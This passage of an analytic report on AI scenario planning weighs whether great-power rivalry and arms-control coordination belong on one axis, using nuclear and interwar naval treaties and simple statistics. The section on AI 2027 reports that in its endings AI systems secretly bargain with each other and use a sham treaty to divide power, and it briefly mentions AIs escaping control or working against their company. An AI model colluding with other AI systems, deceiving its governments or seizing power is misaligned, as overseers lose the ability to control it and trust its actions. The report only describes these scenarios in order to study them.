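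One reply to Downs and colleagues is that an agreement that requires little is still coordination, and a hotline that prevents one mistaken war would be worth more than many deep treaties. Another is that depth is hard to judge when the parties sign. American officials accepted the ABM Treaty partly because Congress would not pay for missile defences, so the treaty looked shallow in 1972, but by the late 1990s it forbade defences the Senate badly wanted.

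A competitive motive, like the one Maurer found behind SALT, also doesn't prove that an agreement is empty, because both sides' programmes may still end up smaller than they would have been. The objection is strongest against treaties that only record what both sides had already decided, most clearly the Moscow Treaty. It is weakest against INF and CFE, under which the Soviet Union gave up weapons its generals wanted to keep.

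### The naval treaties of 1922–1936

The 24 episodes come from one era and mostly from one pair of countries, so the pattern is worth testing on another case. Between the world wars, the main naval powers negotiated four times over the size of their fleets.

The first negotiation succeeded. At the end of the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning large numbers of battleships, and Washington and Tokyo were quarrelling over China, Siberia and the Pacific islands. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 the three countries agreed to a battleship tonnage ratio of 5:5:3, with 1.75 each for France and Italy, and to stop building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. They also scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, so the agreement was deep.

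In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit the number of cruisers, since the treaty had capped only their size. France and Italy declined to take part. The main dispute was between Britain and the United States, which were on good terms. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, many of them small, to protect its trade routes. The Americans, who had few overseas bases, wanted a lower total tonnage and fewer but larger ships with eight-inch guns. The conference broke up in August without an agreement, although neither country feared an attack by the other or had to worry much about cheating.

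The failure soured relations. Winston Churchill, then the British chancellor of the exchequer, told his colleagues that summer that war with the United States was not really unthinkable. The friction came largely from the attempt to write a treaty, but a historian who looked only at the end of 1927 might conclude that it had prevented one.

Britain and the United States both changed government in 1929. Ramsay MacDonald, the new prime minister, reduced the British demand to 50 cruisers and sailed to America to see the new president, Herbert Hoover. In April 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan signed a treaty in London that limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The treaty fits Vaynman's idea that friendly states turn to lightly monitored agreements after a change of leaders. But MacDonald and Hoover seem to have helped by making their intentions clearer, and she proposes a different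 mechanism.

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations in 1933. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second London conference when the others refused it an equal navy. The treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed that March limited the size of ships but not their number.

| Negotiation | Relations between the main parties | Result |
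|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | Tense between the United States and Japan | Agreement |
| Geneva, 1927 | Good | Failure |
| London, 1930 | Good | Agreement |
| London, 1935–36 | Tense between Japan and the other two | Failure |

Every combination occurs once, so φ is zero. But the coding of 1922 is as uncertain as that of 1972. The same conference also produced treaties on China and the Pacific, and Japan agreed to return the territory it had taken in Shandong, so one could call those months a thaw. With that coding, both agreements fall in good years and φ for the four cases drops to −0.58. Adding the four negotiations to the 24 episodes hardly changes φ, which goes from −0.09 to −0.07 under the first coding and from −0.43 to −0.45 under the consistent version of the second.

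*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* gives the Washington treaty 0.4 and the London treaties zero, because they did not last and the signatories ended up at war. These low scores are fair as a measure of durability. But the Washington treaty is still evidence that rivals can agree to limits, since its caps on battleships lasted until the end of 1936.

Coe and Vaynman argue that governments agreed to limit ships but not aircraft or armies because outsiders could more easily see ships being built. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. But a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up a trained army at short notice. Governments would have needed inspectors to verify limits on aircraft or armies, and they could not agree to admit them.

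Their theory does not account for 1927, because cruisers were nearly as easy to watch as battleships and the dispute was over what each navy needed. It does help explain the later failures to agree on land and air forces, although Britain refused inspectors to hide its weakness from a friend rather than an enemy. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about showing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany and might stop trusting it if French inspectors saw how little Britain had to back it.

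## One axis or two in AI scenarios

Tension and failed agreements appear barely linked under one way of coding the nuclear record and moderately linked under another. Whether a link of that size justifies one axis or two depends partly on how planners choose axes.

Pierre Wack developed the two-by-two matrix at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. Two books popularised it in the 1990s, and according to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), consultants came to use it by default for all their scenario work. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* explains that planners choose the two most important and most uncertain forces as the axes. They write a story for each of the four combinations and ask whether a policy would hold up in all of them.

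Ranking forces by importance and uncertainty does not show whether two of them move together. Great-power relations and great-power agreements could easily take the top two places, and the planner might discover only later that some corners of the grid were hard to fill. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a practitioner's guide, warns that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. In 2026 that tendency favours merging rivalry and coordination into one axis, because the present rivalry has few agreed limits. Exaggerating it produces a harsher rivalry with no limits, and reversing it produces friendship with many.

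How much a correlation between the axes matters depends on what planners use them for, and planners disagree about that. In *Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006), van 't Klooster and van Asselt observed professional futurists at work and found three uses, which they called "backbone", "building scaffold" and "foundation". Axes used as a backbone structure the finished scenarios, so an impossible corner leaves the planner with a story nobody believes. Axes used as a scaffold are dropped once the stories exist, so a team can easily abandon a bad corner. But if the scaffold left out two corners, the team will not have thought about them.

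Ramírez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, also found that planners of the same school interpret the matrix in two ways, which their title calls "grid" and "frames". If those words have their usual meanings, people who use the matrix as a grid can learn from a correlation between the axes where futures are likely to cluster. The correlation matters less to people who use the corners as frames, because even an unlikely corner can lead them to question an assumption. Ramírez and Wilkinson wanted planners to make this choice openly, and thought the method was harder than it looked.

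### A set that merges the two

To build its AI scenarios, the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) chose five uncertainties about AI in 2023 and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It tested every outcome against every other, removed the combinations that made no sense, and had experts vote to choose five of the remaining 13. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set with six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

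One of GO-Science's six scales is "global cooperation". At 1, rivalry to build the most powerful and militarised AI drives conflict and disrupts supply chains. At 5, strategic competition and militarisation continue, but nations agree on shared standards and supply chains are fairly stable. Unlike on the merged axis defined at the start, rivalry persists at 5, so rivals can still agree. But conflict and the lack of agreement are at the same end of the scale, so a scenario cannot have high levels of both conflict and agreement.

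Two futures can share a score in the middle of the scale even though a government would prepare for them very differently. In the scenario "Slow Burn", which scores 3, states launch frequent cyberattacks on each other but good defences prevent escalation, and GO-Science describes no new agreement. If Washington and Beijing came close to war over Taiwan while inspectors checked limits on both countries' training runs, that future would also have to score about 3.

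The scenario with the highest score, "Augmented Growth", also mixes two kinds of cooperation. The European Union and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) agree on safety standards, while compliance with wider international rules is only partial. Most of this cooperation is among allies, and past treaties between rivals do little to predict it.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025) also has a single geopolitical axis, stability, which it combines with technology adoption to produce four futures for 2030.

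### Sets that keep them apart

Published scenario sets with separate axes for rivalry and coordination seem to be rare, but some keep the two apart in other ways. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) begins with how governments treat AI companies. Within a future it calls "Light-Touch", it includes separate questions about how Washington could reduce the risk of war or sabotage and how countries could coordinate to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. A reader can answer one pessimistically and the other optimistically, but the paper doesn't list the combinations, so readers don't have to consider any particular one.

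Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a reposted essay, sorts futures by whether AI proves truly powerful, whether catching up with the leader is hard, and whether China is racing. The last criterion measures rivalry. Within each future, a planner can separately consider what the two governments might agree on.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, arranged its five scenarios along two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development. Neither axis describes relations between the great powers.

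### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, has no axes. They wrote the story one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing one ending, they wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same starting point. The endings diverge in October 2027, when a committee decides whether the leading American company should keep using an AI system that may be working against it.

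| Date in the story | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Chinese overtures about an arms control treaty lead nowhere | The same |
| November–December 2027 | China, three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and the president refuses because America is winning | The two countries are level, and diplomats discuss verified limits, but neither government wants to be seen giving in |
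| 2028 | Both countries build weapons designed by AI | Both build robot armies; a summit in June fails, and they agree on a treaty in July |
| Afterwards | They agree in 2029 to end the build-up | Tensions begin to cool in August 2028 |

Both endings of AI 2027 reach a treaty in the middle of an arms race, a combination that a single axis merging rivalry and coordination omits. In the slowdown ending, relations improve after the two governments start replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI, which is the reverse of the order a merged axis suggests.

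AI 2027 is weak evidence that a treaty between rival powers is likely. AI systems negotiate the treaty in both of its endings. In the race ending, the treaty is a sham through which the two countries' AI systems divide power between themselves. In the slowdown ending, the public treaty also conceals a private bargain between the two systems. But the story does show what one careful group found plausible when they weren't using a grid that fixed where a treaty belonged.

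AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best people in every field) from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the deal as a verified ban on runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that under the plan, companies in several countries would scale up slowly and safely.

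*AI 2040* also sketches a Plan B, in which the United States sabotages China's AI projects, according to the company Timewell's guide, *AI 2040 forecast explained*. Washington and Beijing are rivals in both plans, but Washington responds to the rivalry differently in each.

### What merging costs

A single axis that merges rivalry with coordination cannot represent a treaty that rivals signed in a tense year, or one that governments lost in a calm year. The 24 episodes counted earlier show how much history it would leave out.

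Two of the earlier codings matter most here. The conflict coding is based on whether there was serious conflict anywhere. In the thaw coding, four disputed agreements, including SALT I, count as products of improving relations.

| Coding | Tense with agreement | Calm with failure | Episodes a merged axis cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict coding | 7 | 4 | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Thaw coding | 3 | 4 | 7 of 24 (29%) |
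| Thaw coding, with the Biological Weapons Convention and Open Skies also in thaws | 2 | 5 | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| The same, without the five agreements that asked little | 0 | 5 | 5 of 19 (26%) |

A coin toss would wrongly predict whether an episode ended in agreement about half the time. A single axis that merges rivalry and coordination does hardly better under the conflict coding. It does clearly better under the thaw coding, but is still wrong on more than a quarter of the episodes.

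The share it misses depends directly on the correlation. Suppose that half of all episodes are tense and half end in agreement, and let x be the share that are both. Then the share that are calm and end in failure is also x, and the other two combinations each have a share of ½ − x. The formula for φ gives

φ = [x² − (½ − x)²] / ¼ = 4x − 1

so the share a merged axis misses, 2x, equals (1 + φ)/2. With φ at −0.42 this gives 29 per cent, and with φ at −0.09 it gives about 46, so the shortcut works well even though the sample is not evenly split between tense and calm. For a merged axis to miss no more than one episode in ten, φ would have to be −0.8 or stronger. The strongest value in any version of the sample was −0.58.

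Placing mixed cases in the middle of a single scale can hide the difference a planner most needs to know. Using invented scores, suppose May 1972 rates 4 out of 5 for both tension and coordination, and December 2001 rates 2 for both. A merged score that averages coordination with calm (6 minus tension) is 3 in both cases, although Washington was signing the ABM Treaty in 1972 and leaving it in 2001.

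*Polyscene* (2026) describes a scenario-generating program with a similar problem. Its designers ignore any conflict scenario that neither makes nor ends a partnership and leaves every economy unchanged, so a settlement and a frozen stalemate count as the same result. This rule helps keep the list short, but someone deciding whether to keep troops on a border would want to distinguish the two.

These percentages come from a flawed sample, and CFG warns that geopolitical and governance uncertainties limit how useful historical analogies are for advanced AI. Merging the axes could therefore lose less or more information for AI than the percentages suggest. But anyone who merges them also assumes that the two missing corners can be ignored for AI, and nothing in the nuclear record supports that assumption.

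### The missing corners

If scenarios leave out the case where rivals agree to limits, governments may prepare too late. Planners who believe that hostile powers do not sign treaties will see no reason to train inspectors or develop monitoring equipment until relations improve. The final talks on the Partial Test Ban took less than two weeks in 1963, but scientists had been working on detection since 1958. Most verification equipment for AI does not exist yet. In AI 2027, the two governments are already working on it when their diplomats first discuss limits, which is partly why they can agree so quickly in July 2028.

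Planners who leave out scenarios in which rivals agree to limits will also miss the dangers specific to such agreements. Each side looks for whatever the treaty does not count, as both superpowers did when they put more warheads on each missile after 1972. Governments also have to decide how to respond to ambiguous evidence of cheating by a rival they already distrust. Neither problem comes up when rivals have no agreement, and both are milder between friends.

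The other missing scenario combines good relations with no limits. Gray's followers would say this hardly matters, since friends do not need arms control. The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than for AI. The main nuclear danger to each great power was the other's weapons, so it shrank as hostility did. An AI system that escapes control, or one that helps a terrorist build a weapon, is dangerous even if the governments are friends.

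Friendly governments may also compete in ways that make those dangers worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of a "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken their rules to attract investment in AI. This can happen even if no country regards another as an enemy. A planner who put rivalry and coordination on one axis would read a friendly summit as a sign that the problem was being solved, and might cut the budget for dealing with it.

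### The case for merging

A second geopolitical axis makes a scenario set harder to use. If capability and adoption already have an axis each, adding one geopolitical axis makes eight combinations and adding two makes 16. Ministers will not read 16 scenarios, and probably not eight. The essay Kritik Bakış reposted says that reality is more complicated than its yes-or-no questions, but that binary outcomes can make planning easier. A planner with room for only two axes may reasonably use one for technology, which leaves one for politics.

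Tension sometimes prevents agreements. Johnson, Carter and Xi all put arms talks or treaties aside because of other disputes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that relations may deteriorate so far that, once governments understand the risks of AI, they will have neither the time nor the goodwill to set up controls. If that is right, rivalry and coordination may be more closely linked for AI than they were for nuclear weapons.

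The combinations of rivalry and coordination that the scenarios leave out may also be rare. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the lead. He says Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The same obstacle blocked a missile freeze in 1964, and it suggests that a treaty between AI rivals will be hard to reach while one of them is well ahead.

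The corner with good relations and no agreement looks thin for a different reason. Friendly powers in the record lost particular agreements, but none were left with no arms control at all. The four failures during calm relations all culminated within three years, and other agreements continued throughout. American inspectors were still visiting Russian missile bases under START I when the United States left the ABM Treaty. Even in 1927, when Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruisers, the treaty on battleships was in force.

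Rivals have kept arms limits for years at a time, though. The 24 episodes are moments when governments signed or lost an agreement, so they leave out the years in which governments kept one. Washington and Moscow observed limits on their long-range forces from 1980 to 1986, some of the worst years of the Cold War. They also kept to the main limits of New START for years after Russia annexed Crimea. In a sample of years instead of events, rivals with limits would appear quite often.

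### The case for separating

Arms control agreements have often depended on factors that had little to do with tension between the rivals. What satellites could count shaped the 1972 limits, and party politics largely decided the Senate's 1999 vote on the test ban. Similar factors for AI include whether anyone can build a tamper-proof monitoring device and whether Congress would let foreign inspectors into a private company's data centre. Scenario writers who use a single axis for rivalry and coordination cannot vary these factors without also changing the level of rivalry.

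The two factors also call for different policies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from an AI race to rising tension and then to war. It concludes that the measures that would help concern relations between states more than how companies develop AI. Verification research does little to improve those relations in the short run, and a friendly summit does not make training runs easier to check.

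One policy can increase rivalry and also make coordination easier. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, talks fail in December 2027, and Washington tightens its export controls and requires location trackers in all chips. These measures are hostile, but governments could later use the trackers to verify a treaty. The real American rule on rented chips, from November 2026, may have a similar effect, because officials will learn more about who uses large numbers of chips.

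Planners also need to watch for different signs of rivalry and coordination. Military alerts, sanctions and arms sales to the other side's enemies indicate rising tension. Better signs of coming coordination are an agreed definition of an AI incident, technical experts exchanging figures on chips, or a budget for inspectors. In November 2026 the American and Chinese leaders were on friendlier terms than they had been for years, yet the channel for reporting AI incidents was still not working. A planner who tracked rivalry and coordination on one scale would have to record that month as either progress or no progress.

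GO-Science's own decisions also support separating rivalry from coordination. In its 2026 revision, it made job losses a separate uncertainty to avoid "conflating how widely AI is used with how it affects jobs". It generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, but it keeps capability and adoption on separate axes and notes that the assumption may fail. The revision also moved supply constraints into capability because the two were more directly correlated. These decisions are consistent if the test for combining factors is how closely one determines the other. Shortages of chips and data directly affect how fast AI improves, whereas the link between tension and agreement is much weaker.

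### Rivalry as the axis, coordination as a branch

A planner can also keep rivalry as an axis with only two settings, tense and calm, and treat coordination as a branch within each. This still covers all four combinations. The planner gives coordination a separate probability in each setting, which allows for a correlation between tension and coordination without treating it as a rule.

To take invented numbers, suppose a British planner thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that American–Chinese relations will be tense in the early 2030s, and a 25 per cent chance of a binding limit on AI if they are calm. The planner still needs the chance of a limit if relations are tense. The historical sample cannot give that chance directly, because its even split between agreements and failures comes from how the cases were chosen. But the sample gives an odds ratio, ad/(bc) in the notation used for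 φ. That ratio stays the same if the compiler includes too many agreements or failures, provided the choice has nothing to do with tension.

The odds ratio is (7 × 4)/(8 × 5) = 0.7 on the conflict coding and (3 × 4)/(8 × 9) = 0.17 on the thaw coding. A 25 per cent chance is odds of one to three, or 0.333. Multiplying by 0.7 gives odds of 0.233, which is a probability of 19 per cent. Multiplying by 0.17 gives odds of 0.056, or about 5 per cent. The four futures then have these probabilities:

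| Future | Conflict coding | Thaw coding |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, with a binding limit | 11% | 3% |
| Tense, without one | 49% | 57% |
| Calm, with a binding limit | 10% | 10% |
| Calm, without one | 30% | 30% |

The dispute about how to code the 1960s and 1970s affects whether a planner should keep funding verification work if relations turn out tense. The work is worth funding if the benefits of being ready for a treaty would exceed about five times the cost when those decades are coded as conflict, or 19 times when they are coded as a thaw. If preparation is inexpensive and a treaty would matter a great deal, the funding can be worthwhile under either coding.

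Whether scenarios need one axis or two depends on what coordination means. The next table uses the four steps from the start of the report, again with invented probabilities for calm relations. It applies the thaw coding's odds ratio to every step, which is a rough assumption because the sample covers agreements, not talks.

| Coordination means | Chance if calm | Chance if tense | Tense with coordination | Calm without it | Total a merged axis omits |
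|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 95% | 76% | 46% | 2% | 48% |
| Risk-reduction measures | 70% | 28% | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Binding limits | 25% | 5% | 3% | 30% | 33% |
| Binding limits with inspection | 10% | 2% | 1% | 36% | 37% |

If coordination means talks, it is likely whether relations are tense or calm, and the merged axis fails because it leaves out rivals who talk while relations are tense. The American and Chinese talks on AI since 2024 belong in the talks row or the one below it. If coordination means limits with inspectors, a treaty between tense rivals is so unlikely on these numbers that a planner might give it a paragraph instead of a full scenario. The merged axis then fails mainly because it implies that good relations always bring inspections. So two planners who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about whether rivalry rules out coordination, because they mean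 different things by coordination.

One drawback of the branch is that it requires probabilities, which many scenario writers avoid. GO-Science, for example, treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its report. A planner who does the same can still write the branches without probabilities, but readers won't then see that some are much less likely than others.

The branch also puts tension before agreement, although reaching or failing to reach an agreement can change the level of tension. The treaty in the slowdown ending of AI 2027 eases tension, while the failure of the 1927 naval conference soured relations between Britain and the United States. A planner can allow for this by estimating tension again after the branch, so a tense start followed by a treaty can lead to a calmer decade.

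Finally, the best arrangement of axes depends on who is planning and for what purpose. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists six axes for AI crises and picks three for each of four crisis types, and no axis appears in all four. Scenarios about war need tension as an axis more than scenarios about accidents do. For a British planner, a treaty between Washington and Beijing is an uncertainty, because Britain cannot decide whether they sign it. The American and Chinese governments partly control that choice, so they should list the treaty among the policies they are testing, as the AI Futures Project does with its Plan A and Plan B.
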